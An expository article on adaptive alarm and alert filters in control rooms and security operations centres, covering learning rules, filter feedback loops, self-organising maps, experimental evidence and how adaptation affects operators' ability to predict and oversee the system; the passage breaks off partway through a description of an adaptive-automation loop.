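# Adaptive and predictable decision-support systems: learning, operator anticipation and human oversight

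## Adaptive systems and the operator's need to anticipate them

Decision-support systems are computer systems that select, rank, summarise or recommend, but leave the decision to a person. Air traffic controllers, pilots, reactor crews and military staffs use them, usually because raw information arrives faster than anyone can read it. The operator is the person who uses the output, supervises the system and is accountable for the result. Some of these systems always behave the same way, while others, called adaptive, change their behaviour in response to the situation, the operator or new data. Adaptation can make the help fit the operator's current needs, but it can also leave the operator unsure what the system will do next or what it has left out. Since the late 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued over how much adaptation an operator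 can safely supervise.

### An operator and a filtered alarm list

An operator in the control room of an offshore oil platform works from a list of alarms, which gains a line whenever a measurement crosses a limit or a piece of equipment fails. The list is short on a quiet shift. During an emergency shutdown, many alarms appear in quick succession as pumps stop and pressures drop. Nearly all of them are normal effects of the shutdown, but one may be for a valve that should have closed and didn't.

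The President's Commission on the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no system to help the crew by suppressing the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage, but according to the Commission, nobody ever resolved the problem.

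A filter is the part of a decision-support system that determines what the operator sees and in what order. Under the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), the main alarm list during a shutdown should omit the expected alarms from stopped pumps and low pressures but keep those that still matter, such as valves failing to close. Alarm engineers use "filtering" more narrowly. In the Directorate's terms, filtering makes an alarm unavailable everywhere in the system, while suppression removes it from the main displays but leaves it on a more detailed screen. The Directorate recommends suppression. Nuclear operators in an alarm study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also opposed complete removal, partly because they sometimes used unimportant alarms to check that events had gone as expected.

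The operator on the platform can see the main alarm list but has little time to check the suppressed alarms, which are one screen away. If the main list has no line for low pressure, either the pressure is fine or the filter has hidden the alarm. The list doesn't show which, so the operator has to know what the filter does in a shutdown.

That knowledge is part of the operator's mental model, a working understanding of what the system does and when it errs. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a review of research on people working with AI, states that mental models let people anticipate future task conditions. Predictability is how well the operator can anticipate the system's behaviour, from experience or an explanation.

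### Four kinds of rule

An alarm filter turns the incoming alarms, *a*, into the list on the screen, *L*. The simplest filter has fixed rules, so *L* = *f*(*a*). For example, it might always send low-priority alarms to a second screen. Anyone who knows the rule and the alarms can work out the list.

Fixed rules can also respond to the situation. In that case, *L* = *f*(*a*, *s*), where *s* is the state of the plant. Under the Directorate's shutdown rule, for example, the same low-pressure alarm appears on the main list during normal operation but not during an emergency shutdown. The system counts as adaptive because its behaviour changes with *s*, even though *f* stays the same. The Directorate gives nine example conditions in which an alarm system should remain usable, from start-up through small and severe disturbances to emergency shutdown, and engineers can write down beforehand what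 *f* does in each.

In a learning system the rule itself changes with experience, so *f* needs a date: *L* = *f*ₜ(*a*, *s*). Suppose the filter ranks alarms by how often operators have acted on them. The same alarms in the same plant state can then give one list in March and a different one in June. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that this makes an accurate mental model much harder to keep, since users may not notice that the logic has changed, or may not be able to revise their understanding to match. (A developer who installs a new model produces a similar break all at once.)

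Self-organisation differs again, because no single *f* exists. Suppose each section of the platform has its own small filter, which shows fewer alarms when the neighbouring filters are busy. The main list results from all those local adjustments. The local rules could be simple and permanent, and the filters need not learn anything, but no engineer has written a rule for the list as a whole. Someone has to run or simulate the system to find out how the list behaves in a severe disturbance. The National Academies committee says researchers still need to study the emergent behaviour of several interdependent AI systems.

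Systems also differ in who makes the change. Following earlier work, the National Academies committee distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system sets its own level of automation, from adaptable automation, in which the operator sets it. In a small example of adaptable automation, an operator tired of a nuisance alarm can "shelve" it, moving it by hand from the main alarm list to a separate one. The main attraction of adaptable automation is that operators can anticipate and prepare for changes they order themselves. The drawback is added workload, the mental demand that a task places on the operator. In a severe disturbance, the operator may have no attention left for adjusting the system.

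### How a fully specified system can still surprise

If a filter has the form *f*(*a*, *s*), an engineer with its specification, the alarms and the plant state can derive the list exactly. An operator trying to anticipate the list can still go wrong in several ways.

One obstacle to anticipating the system is the number of rules. The Directorate gives 5,000 alarm tags as an example of more than any operator can be expected to remember. With nine plant conditions, the specification for 5,000 alarms contains 45,000 decisions to show or hide an alarm. Operators don't learn these individually. They learn a principle, such as "after a shutdown, the consequences of the shutdown disappear from the list", which works well until a case arises where the written rule is different.

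The operator may also know the rule but be wrong about the plant state *s*, which the filter takes from signals. If the logic has registered a shutdown in one section and the operator believes the whole plant is running normally, the missing alarms will look like a sign that nothing is wrong. The Directorate guards against one version of this error by requiring an alarm to stay visible where its suppression depends on an untrustworthy signal. This is surely right for safety, but it makes the alarm list depend on the health of the sensors as well as on the plant, so the operator would also have to know the sensors' condition to predict the list.

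*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum on airliner cockpits, describes devices that level an aircraft off at an altitude the pilot has selected. Some high-performance aircraft climbed towards that altitude so fast that pilots doubted the device would stop the climb, although it was working properly. The pilots stepped in to slow the climb and, by doing so, disabled the altitude-capture function. Researchers later used the term "automation surprises" for episodes in which automation behaves in ways its operators do not expect. Billings drew from the case the design rule that automation must both be predictable and appear predictable, which "are not always the same thing". Predictability therefore depends on the operator as much as on the system's rule. The engineer who wrote *f* and the operator who has seen it work through three shutdowns may find the same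 filter predictable to quite different degrees.

### Why oversight needs prediction

Human oversight is the operator's ability to notice that a system is wrong and correct it in time. To notice an error, the operator needs an expectation to compare the output with. Billings writes that to recognise aberrant behaviour, a pilot must know exactly what to expect of the automation when it performs correctly, and must treat all unpredicted behaviour as aberrant.

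The reasoning has a simple probabilistic form. After seeing an output, the odds that the system is faulty are

odds before × P(output | faulty) ÷ P(output | healthy).

Suppose that during a shutdown a healthy filter leaves a certain pressure alarm on the main list one time in a hundred, while a faulty filter leaves it there half the time. An operator who sees the alarm should multiply the odds of a fault by 50. Now suppose the filter adapts, and for reasons the operator cannot follow, a healthy one leaves the alarm on the list 40 times in a hundred. The multiplier falls to 1.25, so the operator learns almost nothing about the filter from the same alarm. These figures are invented, but the principle is general. An output is evidence of a fault only to the extent that a healthy system would rarely produce it, so an operator who thinks a healthy system might do anything cannot tell from the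 output whether the system is faulty.

If the 40 cases in the example all occur in one plant condition, and the operator can see which condition holds, the operator can again form a sharp expectation of what the adaptive filter will do. Variation does much less harm when it depends on something the operator can see.

Even when a system does not adapt, oversight can fail if operators lack a good baseline for what is normal. The President's Commission reported that a shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. One more lit alarm is easy to miss in such a room. Alarm designers have tried to supply the missing baseline. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate suggests generating an alarm when an expected alarm fails to occur. EPRI, the US electric industry's research institute, describes an aid that highlights the unusual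 alarms after a plant trip without removing any others from view. Its designers can use a simulator and past alarm records to identify the alarms common to many upsets.

Prediction also matters to the wider task. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. In Endsley's account, people rely on mental models for all three, using them to direct attention to relevant information and to project events forward. An operator with an outdated model of the filter may look for information in the wrong place before making any wrong judgement.

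### Predicting outputs, errors and aims

"Predictable" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about adaptive systems often slide between them.

Predicting exact outputs, meaning the lines that will appear, is the most demanding kind of prediction and the most useful for catching a single wrong omission. An operator can reasonably predict the list given the alarms and the plant state, or, more loosely, the limits within which the list will fall. An operator who could predict the whole list without that information would have no use for the list. Billings asks for both kinds of reasonable prediction, covering the nominal behaviour and the range of allowable behaviours.

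Predicting a system's errors is a different skill from predicting its output. An operator may not know which lines will appear but still know that the filter does badly when two faults occur together, and so check the suppressed alarms whenever that happens. Billings observes that pilots who have flown an automated aircraft for long enough learn which elements they can trust, but warns that most then become less suspicious of those elements, even if the elements become unreliable. With AI systems, the operator's knowledge may be unreliable from the start. Endsley notes that users form their own picture of the system's capabilities and limits through experience, and that this picture is often wrong.

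The operator may instead know what the designers built the system to achieve. Billings makes this a separate requirement because anyone monitoring another party has to understand what that party is trying to accomplish. An operator who knows that the filter exists to hide the consequences of a shutdown can judge whether an unfamiliar list fits that purpose, even without having foreseen the list. But many lists fit the same purpose, including some bad ones, so an operator using this test will miss a flawed selection that looks reasonable. Billings expected pilots to find a poor machine decision much harder to detect than a misbehaving subsystem.

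Learning affects a system's aim, outputs and errors unequally. In the filter that ranks alarms by past use, the aim stays the same indefinitely while the outputs drift. The errors may drift too, and that is probably the most dangerous combination, because the operator keeps making extra checks where the errors used to be.

### Billings's case for limiting adaptation

The classic statement of the conflict between predictability and adaptability comes from a list of attributes that Billings thought cockpit automation should have. He listed them in pairs, an idea he credits to Fadden, of Boeing: accountable and subordinate, predictable and adaptable, comprehensible and flexible, dependable and informative, error-resistant and error-tolerant. In his view, more attention to one member of a pair may require less attention to the other, though the two are not true opposites. This does not apply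 to every pair, since he calls error resistance and error tolerance complementary in every respect, but he thinks predictability and adaptability do conflict.

He uses "adaptable" broadly, to mean capable of modification as circumstances change, so the term covers what later writers call adaptive systems as well as those they call adaptable. His examples include alerts that the aircraft inhibits by itself during take-off and the range of control options from which pilots choose. His argument, spread over several pages, is roughly as follows.

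1. Pilots answer for the safety of the flight, and automation can fail, so pilots must monitor it.
2. To monitor it they must recognise failures, either from a specific warning or by noticing abnormal behaviour.
3. To notice abnormal behaviour they must know what normal behaviour is, including its permitted range.
4. As automation becomes more adaptive, it acquires more behaviours in more circumstances, and pilots find normal behaviour harder to know, even when the system meets its specification.
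5. So where a human must monitor automation and make up for its failures, designers should constrain its adaptability.

The second step would not hold if warnings caught every failure, because pilots would then not need to recognise abnormal behaviour for themselves. Billings thinks critical systems should probably have both warnings and pilots who can recognise such behaviour, and his memorandum includes accidents in which the warning device had also failed. The fourth step is the one that needs evidence. Billings supports it with incidents and with questions pilots reportedly asked about their aircraft, such as what it was doing and what it would do next. This evidence shows that complex automation confuses people, but it does not isolate adaptation as the cause. A wide repertoire of behaviour might confuse pilots very little if it were tied to conditions they could plainly see.

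The argument also applies to adaptable systems, in which the operator controls the changes. A 1976 incident report describes a wide-body aircraft that landed with its autopilot still engaged, in a mode that let the pilot steer through it, without any of the crew noticing. The aircraft seemed to hang just above the runway with its nose 14 degrees up, and its tail struck the ground. Some airlines responded by disabling the mode so that crews had fewer options. An adaptable system is predictable only to an operator who remembers its current setting.

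Billings accepts the adaptations that airliners already had, and he says that inflexible systems raise training costs and may sap the operator's initiative. He says only of future decision-making systems that they "should probably not be adaptable".

Billings himself raises the best complication to his argument, which is that people are extremely adaptable and therefore hard to predict, yet airliners have always had them in the cockpit. Airlines deal with this through training, standard operating procedures, regular proficiency checks and other safeguards. Billings concludes that if adaptable people need constraints, so does adaptable automation. The same facts allow a more hopeful reading, in which an adaptable agent can become predictable enough for shared work provided that an institution trains it, checks it and holds it to procedures. The two readings are closer than they look, because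 a standard procedure is a constraint on adaptation. It fixes the few aspects of a pilot's behavior that colleagues rely on and leaves the pilot free to adapt in most others.

Junior copilots are a harder case, because they learn on the job and captains adjust to them. Billings replies that a captain will probably have less confidence in an inanimate system whose inner workings are less clear. This is plausible, but it does not show that the learning system is less predictable than the copilot. A better reason to distinguish them may be that every captain was once a copilot and knows how beginners go wrong, while nobody has that kind of familiarity with a learning filter.

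### Mutual predictability

Billings describes a one-way relation in which a person watches a machine. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) start from people working together and ask what automation would need to join in. They argue that joint activity depends on the participants' ability to predict one another's attitudes and actions. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* restates the requirements for automation that follow from this work. A machine team member should be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict others, and its state, capacities, changes and upcoming actions should be obvious to the people who supervise it. It should also be directable, meaning that its partners can deliberately modify what it does as conditions and priorities change. Otherwise, the platform operator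 could see a bad list coming but do nothing about it.

Klein and colleagues accept that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable. They add that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to the operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may become to adapt in return.

1. People who depend on one another can plan their own actions only when they can predict what the others will do.
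2. An operator therefore adapts to a system by building habits around its expected behaviour.
3. Such habits repay the effort only while that behaviour lasts.
4. A system that keeps adjusting itself to the operator may upset the habits and cause confusion.
5. So the operator has less reason to form them, and may stop trying.

An operator on the platform might learn that the filter tends to rank pressure alarms from one section too low, and so check that section's detailed screen after every disturbance. Because the operator never responds to those alarms on the main list, the learning filter ranks them even lower. It has adapted to a habit that the operator formed in response to the filter. After a few such rounds, a sensible operator might stop making special checks and accept the list as presented.

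The reluctance Klein and colleagues describe is a hypothesis until someone measures it. If it is correct, the loss could be considerable, because operators' own adaptation is valuable. Endsley points out that people can often compensate for an unreliable system by paying closer attention when it is likely to have trouble. A filter that fits its operator better but discourages this compensation could make their combined performance worse than before, even if every list it produced were slightly better.

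Fixed rules can also be hard to anticipate in conditions their designers did not foresee. The National Academies chapter on team decision making reports that automated systems have tended to be brittle. Under overload they break down suddenly, often without warning, whereas human performance usually declines gradually. According to the chapter, systems that rely on statistics are frequently less brittle than purely rule-based ones, and self-learning is another source of flexibility. For example, an operator can easily anticipate a shutdown rule written for nine plant conditions when one of those nine occurs. In a tenth condition that nobody foresaw, the operator can predict the rule's output only by knowing how it fails outside its range, and few operators will have had the chance to learn that.

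Timing is also a difficulty. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes the engineer William Rouse's 1988 criteria for adaptive aid. Help should increase when a person's performance would otherwise fall to an unacceptable level, and the system will quite likely have to start the change itself because the person is already overloaded. But an overloaded person is also badly placed to keep track of the change. Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that self-adapting automation, as it then stood, was a potentially serious threat to the pilot's authority. Prinzel quotes this warning too, but holds that such concerns should not stop research on the effects of this automation. Because it may be impossible to study any new technology fully before it enters service, he wants human factors researchers to contribute while engineers are still developing it.

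## How adaptive filters choose what an operator sees

An alarm filter first separates the alarms that the operator needs now from the rest, a stage engineers call processing. The second stage, availability, determines whether the system discards the remaining alarms, suppresses them or lists them somewhere less prominent. Learning and self-organisation change the processing, but a processing mistake does much more harm if the operator cannot find the missing alarm.

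### Rules written in advance

Suppose a pump on the oil platform trips, meaning that it shuts down automatically. A few seconds later the flow in its pipe drops below a set limit, and the computer registers a low-flow alarm. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, classify the techniques that a rule-based system can apply to such an alarm. (This is the NRC study whose operators objected to complete removal.) A system that combined the main techniques would work like this:

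1. *Signal checks.* The system compares the reading with those of related sensors, in case the flow meter has failed, and waits a fixed time to see whether the drop persists.
2. *Nuisance rules.* These catch alarms that have no importance in the present state of the plant, such as low pressure during start-up.
3. *Redundancy rules.* These catch alarms that are true but add nothing. Once a tank's level passes its "high-high" limit, the earlier "high" alarm is redundant. Once a pump has tripped, so is the low flow that follows.
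4. *Availability.* The system discards, sets aside or demotes whatever the rules have caught.

The low-flow alarm is genuine and relevant, so it passes the signal checks and the nuisance rules, but a redundancy rule flags it. Suppression removes it from the main display, though the operator can still retrieve it. Dynamic prioritisation moves it to a separate low-priority list that is always visible. The priority is dynamic because the alarm would have gone to the main list if the pump had been running.

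Suppressing alarms reduces distraction, but a suppressed alarm takes effort to retrieve, and designers cannot foresee every disturbance in which it might matter. Dynamic prioritisation hides no alarms, but the operator has to distinguish between two alarm lists under pressure.

Every omission in a rule-based filter follows from a written rule, so an operator can in principle find out that a low-flow alarm is missing because the pump tripped. But the rules may depend on many inputs, including, in some systems, how busy the operator is. O'Hara and colleagues warn that a system combining several processing methods may become too complex for operators to interpret when they have to act quickly.

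### Six reactor crews and eight alarm systems

Designers of alarm filters typically aimed to cut alarms by half. Experiments before 2000, several of which O'Hara and colleagues review, disagreed on whether this helped. In 1985, Baker and colleagues gave two-person crews a filter that discarded about half the alarms. Crews detected 81 percent of the events that came early in a scenario but only 51 percent of those that came late, and filtering did little to prevent the decline. A Japanese system that used three colours to show alarm priority did better. In tests with nine crews, it helped operators notice a second malfunction sooner in three of four scenarios. But many of the early experiments changed several features at once, so it was hard to tell which one had made the difference.

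O'Hara and colleagues therefore varied the features separately. Twelve operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland volunteered, forming six crews of one reactor operator and one turbine operator. They worked in a full simulator at Halden in Norway, which ran a model closely related to the one in their own plant's training simulator. The experiment had three levels of alarm processing, the lowest of which showed every alarm. The middle level applied time delays and nuisance rules, which cut the alarms by about 50 percent. The highest added redundancy rules and cut them by about 75 percent.

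The study also compared three displays. The first had tiles for about 1,400 alarms, each in a fixed place. The second, a mixed display, had a small set of tiles for key alarms and put the others in message lists. The third combined message lists with alarms built into diagrams of the plant. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight conditions. Five used the mixed display: one without processing, and four that paired a 50 or 75 percent cut with either suppression or dynamic prioritisation. Two used the full tile display, with and without suppression of nuisance alarms, and the last used the plant diagrams with nuisance alarms suppressed.

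Each crew completed 16 trials, one easier and one harder scenario in every condition, for a total of 96. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included a turbine trip, a small loss of coolant and oil in the compressed-air system. The researchers scored the plant's behaviour against an ideal response, and an expert scored each crew against a checklist of the steps a good crew should take. To test situation awareness, the researchers blanked the screens three times in each scenario and asked the operators about the plant's recent, present and future state. The operators also rated their workload.

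All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. No alarm feature significantly affected the plant score. The few effects on the crews' actions, workload and situation awareness were modest, and mostly depended on how hard the scenario was or when the researchers measured them. The researchers treated these effects cautiously because they had run many tests and counted anything below *p* = 0.1 as significant.

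The researchers concluded that no flaw in the experiment had masked real differences between the alarm systems. They thought that all eight systems were good, that the control room offered plenty of other information, and that the operators changed how they gathered information. When alarms became numerous, many operators stopped using the message lists and watched the tiles. One operator stopped using the alarm system once he had recognised the disturbance.

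With only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, removing three alarms in four did no obvious harm, which is encouraging for filtering. But these crews knew what the filter was doing. They had received a day of instruction and at least two days of practice, and before each scenario the researchers described the processing and availability in use. Operators would not get such a briefing if a filter had changed its own rules since their last shift.

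The operators' preferences were much clearer than the differences in their performance. All 12 ranked the unprocessed alarms last, and 10 ranked the 75 percent cut first. Ten also preferred suppression to dynamic prioritisation. They found little of use on the low-priority list and worried that someone might read the wrong list. Nobody identified important information that the rules had removed in the 16 scenarios, but several operators feared that the strictest processing might remove some, and one said that his preference for it assumed the logic was 100 percent correct. They also opposed letting operators change the level of processing during a shift, because a colleague might misread the situation. The NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000) used these results to strengthen the agency's guidance for reviewing control rooms, including its guidance on access to suppressed alarms.

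### A naval display that dimmed symbols

St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, found a clearer benefit from a gentler filter. In a simulated air defence task, 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded airspace and responded to significant threats. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25 percent compared with a display that dimmed nothing, with an especially large benefit for threats in more peripheral locations. Twenty-five of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display.

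The users spot-checked the ratings, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. The filter apparently sped up their search without replacing their judgement. A dimmed aircraft's symbol stays in its place on the map, so checking it can take as little as a glance, whereas checking a suppressed alarm requires going to another screen. This may be why the users kept checking, though a comparison with a display that removed the symbols would be needed to confirm it.

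Someone must also choose the threat rating below which a symbol fades. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an experiment comparing medium and high cut-offs for a declutter algorithm. A higher cut-off gives a cleaner screen but leaves more aircraft for the user to spot-check.

The reactor and naval filters both followed fixed rules. The two experiments are therefore evidence that filtering is useful, but they do not show whether a filter that learns would be better or worse.

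### Ranking learned from operators' responses

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, are similarly overloaded with alerts and have long records of how analysts dealt with them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI on these alerts. A learned filter describes each alert as a list of numbers, called features, and fits a function that maps them to "pass" or "suppress". A learned ranking maps the features to a score and sorts the queue by it. Both can be trained on past alerts and what analysts did about them. The paper *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that imitates analysts' actions, closing harmless alerts automatically and escalating critical ones.

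The simplest version for the oil platform would keep one score *q* for each type of alarm, as an estimate of how often operators act on it. After each alarm, the system updates the score:

*q*ₙₑw = *q*ₒₗd + *η*(*r* − *q*ₒₗd)

Here *r* is 1 if the operator acted and 0 if not, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets how much each response changes the score. Suppose *η* is 0.1, a certain pressure alarm has a score of 0.25, and the filter hides anything below 0.20. The operator ignores the alarm three times in a quiet week. The score falls to 0.225, then 0.203, then 0.182, and the alarm disappears from the main list without anyone having decided to hide it. In a real system with many features, the score could also fall because operators had ignored a similar alarm.

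Important alerts can be extremely rare in the training data. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. A filter that hid every alert there would be right about 99.99 percent of the time. The survey therefore recommends measuring how much of the queue a filter removes at a fixed rate of missed threats. It also recommends testing the filter on alerts generated after the training period and reporting how its performance declines over time.

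### The filter feedback loop

Once the pressure alarm's score has fallen to 0.182, the operator can no longer respond to the alarm on the main list. The score then keeps falling towards zero if the system counts the absence of a response as *r* = 0, or stays at 0.182 indefinitely if the system updates it only when the alarm appears on that list. Either way, the score cannot rise, even if the alarm becomes important next month, so a few uneventful shifts have the same lasting effect as solid evidence that the alarm does not matter.

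In a filter feedback loop, operators respond only to what the filter shows them, and their responses then train the filter. Ndichu and colleagues describe the same connection in security work, where analysts' feedback is used in later filtering.

Alarms that stay on the list suffer a milder form of the problem, because operators look at the top more often than at the bottom:

P(response) = P(operator looks at that position) × P(operator acts, having looked)

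Suppose two alarms both deserve action half the time, but one is at the top of the list and the other is far down. If the operator looks at the top position 90 percent of the time and the lower one 30 percent, the response rates will be 45 and 15 percent. A filter trained on these rates will score the top alarm three times as high as the other, and new responses will appear to confirm the difference as long as the order stays the same.

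A filter trained to imitate analysts will learn their shortcuts along with their expertise. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a steady stream of uninformative alerts start to skim by severity, rely on the severity scores their tools supply, and set up blanket suppression rules.

To break the loop, the system needs operators' responses to alarms that it would otherwise have hidden. It can collect some by keeping suppressed alarms in a list that operators can open, and recording *r* = 1 whenever an operator acts on an alarm from that list. But the operators at Halden were reluctant to scroll through even pages of ordinary alarms and often gave up when they were busy, so these corrections would probably be scarcest during a severe disturbance.

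The system could instead show a small random sample of the hidden alarms on the main list. If it shows one in 20, the training should give each sampled alarm 20 times the weight, because it represents 20 hidden ones. This removes the bias, although the resulting estimates can be very uncertain when important alarms are rare. Sampling also makes oversight harder, because even a filter that works properly would show one in 20 of the alarms it would otherwise hide, so an unexpected alarm on the list becomes weaker evidence of a fault. Marking the sampled alarms would solve that problem, though operators might then learn to ignore them.

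### Kohonen's self-organising map

A filter can also group alarms without using any record of operators' responses. The self-organising map, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s, is a well-known way to do this. The map is a row or grid of units, and each unit stands for one group. Unit *i* holds a typical message, or prototype, **w**ᵢ, in the same numerical form as the incoming messages. When a message **x** arrives, the system finds the unit *c* with the nearest prototype and puts the message in that group. It then moves the prototypes towards the message:

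**w**ᵢ(*t* + 1) = **w**ᵢ(*t*) + *α*(*t*) *h*_ci(*t*) [**x**(*t*) − **w**ᵢ(*t*)]

The learning rate *α* sets the step size. The neighbourhood function *h*_ci is 1 for the winning unit and smaller for units further from it on the grid. Because neighbouring units move together, adjacent groups come to contain similar messages. Nobody specifies the groups beforehand. A display can show one line per group, or hide the groups that an engineer has labelled as routine.

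An example with invented numbers shows how the categories move. Suppose each message is a number from 0 to 10 that measures how fast a pressure is changing, and three units in a row, A, B and C, start with prototypes at 2, 5 and 8. The learning rate is 0.2, and the neighbourhood function is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for a unit next to it and 0 beyond that. An engineer has labelled group A "slow drift, routine", and the filter hides its messages. Then five messages arrive, all with the value 6, and group B wins each time.

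| | Prototype A | Prototype B | Prototype C | Boundary between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| After one message at 6 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| After five messages at 6 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

At the start, a pressure change of 3.6 belongs to group B, and the operator sees it. After a single message at 6, it belongs to group A, and the filter hides it. After five such messages, the filter hides every change between 3.5 and about 4.7, even though no operator has responded to any message and no message in that range has arrived. Group A is still labelled "slow drift, routine" although its contents have changed, so an operator who relies on the label will be wrong about what the filter hides.

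Engineers usually shrink the learning rate and the neighbourhood during training until the map settles. If they then freeze it, it assigns each message to the nearest prototype by a fixed rule, and they can inspect the boundaries before anyone relies on them. A map that has to follow changing conditions needs a learning rate that stays above zero, so its boundaries can keep moving. Those boundaries also depend on the order in which messages arrive, so engineers could not work them out from the week's totals alone.

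A map of this kind does not learn operators' habits, because it never uses their responses. But it groups alarms by similarity, which is a poor guide to importance. It will group a rare and dangerous alarm with a thousand harmless ones that resemble it.

### Tests of learned filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent research covers the accuracy of learned filters better than their effect on the people who use them. Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 and found that only a small subset included evidence from real operations. They report little evidence that the many technically sophisticated systems stay effective over time and as organisations and data change.

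*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares three methods for deciding which security alerts to escalate when analysts' time is limited. One learns actions from rewards, another isolates unusual operational patterns, and the third learns what harmless alerts look like and flags departures from them. On the same test set, the methods prioritized largely different clusters of alerts. The paper treats this difference as a strength because the methods complement one another, but it also means that replacing one reasonable method with another could change much of what an analyst sees first.

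*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a field trial of an AI assistant that helps analysts in a security operations centre investigate alerts but does not filter them. The researchers, who worked inside the centre, built the assistant to gather evidence and draft reports, while analysts keep the final decision. The researchers used it in their own work first, and experienced analysts could then choose to use it for the last four months of the study.

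*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw all the alarms, and another had a filter that removed the non-critical ones. The filter made little difference in two simpler scenarios. In a third, which flooded participants with alarms, those with the filter were significantly less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, though they set the cooling less accurately. The paper also counts their longer "response times" against the filter, but it defines response time in this scenario as how long the participant kept the plant stable, so a longer time looks like an advantage.

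Another group also had AI decision support, which detected the fault early and suggested steps suited to the situation. This group reacted and recovered faster than participants with only the filter and on-screen procedures in the two simpler scenarios, but had almost no advantage in the flood. Amazu and colleagues do not describe the filter as learning from its users, so their experiment is further evidence for filtering but not for learning. Isolating the effect of learning would require giving comparable operators either a filter that keeps learning or a frozen copy of it, which none of these three studies did.

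### The price of checking the hidden list

How much time a filter saves depends on how much checking it requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown on the platform produces 400 alarms, of which the filter hides 300 and leaves 100 on the main list. Three of the hidden alarms (1%) and 17 of those on the main list are important, and the operator takes three seconds to read each alarm.

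Reading all 400 alarms takes 20 minutes and reading the main list takes five, so the filter saves 15 minutes. An operator who then reads the 300 hidden alarms loses that saving, but still reaches the important alarms sooner on average because the filter has put most of them first. In an unfiltered list with the important alarms scattered at random, the operator reaches each important alarm after about 10 minutes on average. With the filter, the average is about 2.5 minutes for the 17 on the main list and 12.5 minutes for the three hidden ones, or four minutes overall.

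An operator in a shutdown will rarely have 15 minutes for the hidden list. The alternative is to check part of it.

| What the operator reads | Time | Important alarms found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main list only | 5 minutes | 17 |
| Main list and 30 hidden alarms chosen at random | 6.5 minutes | 17.3 on average |
| Main list and 30 hidden alarms from a known weak spot | 6.5 minutes | 19 |
| Main list and all 300 hidden alarms | 20 minutes | 20 |

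Random checks are a poor way to find a few important alarms among hundreds. An operator who checks 30 of 300 hidden alarms has only a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the three important ones. A 95 percent chance would require checking about 190 alarms, which would take 9.5 minutes. Quicker checks would help, as they probably did on the naval display. If the hidden alarms stayed on the screen, dimmed, and a glance took half a second, the operator could check all 300 in 2.5 minutes.

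The targeted check in the table does far better than the random one in the same 90 seconds. This result assumes that the operator knows the filter performs badly in one section of the platform, and that this section contains 30 of the hidden alarms, including two of the three important ones. Knowing where the filter errs therefore helps the operator find nearly two additional important alarms per shutdown.

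Suppose the filter then learns to hide only two important alarms and show 18. If its errors are now concentrated in a different section and the operator keeps checking the old one, the 30 alarms checked there may be no better than a random sample, which would contain 0.2 important alarms on average. The operator would then find about 18.2 important alarms, compared with 19 before the filter improved.

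## What adaptation gains when workload and conditions change

A fixed filter removes the same share of alarms in a quiet hour as in an emergency. In the shutdown example, hiding 300 of the 400 alarms saved the platform operator 15 minutes of reading. In a quiet hour with eight alarms, the same 75 percent cut saves 18 seconds, which the operator could easily have spared, and removes most of what there was to look at. De Greef and Arciszewski write in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips and people lose track of the situation.

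Some automation adds work when operators are already busy. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives an example of what the aviation researcher Earl Wiener called "clumsy" automation. If air traffic control changes the runway late in a descent, the crew must reprogram the flight management system during their busiest few minutes.

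Designers of adaptive automation try to even out the operator's workload by giving more help at busy times and less at quiet ones. Another argument for adaptation is that a fixed model becomes less accurate over months or years as conditions diverge from those in the data engineers used to build it.

### The adaptive-automation loop

An adaptive system needs a way to detect when the operator is busy. In the NASA study *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) used a simple one. Participants cleared simulated aircraft for landing on a radar display while watching a gauge on a second screen, and pressed a key whenever its pointer left the green zone. The gauge was unrelated to the aircraft and served only to measure how much attention participants had left.

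1. *Measure.* Each minute, the computer recorded the share of pointer deviations that the participant caught.
2. *Estimate the load.* A low share counted as a sign of overload. The baseline was the participant's own average in a practice session.
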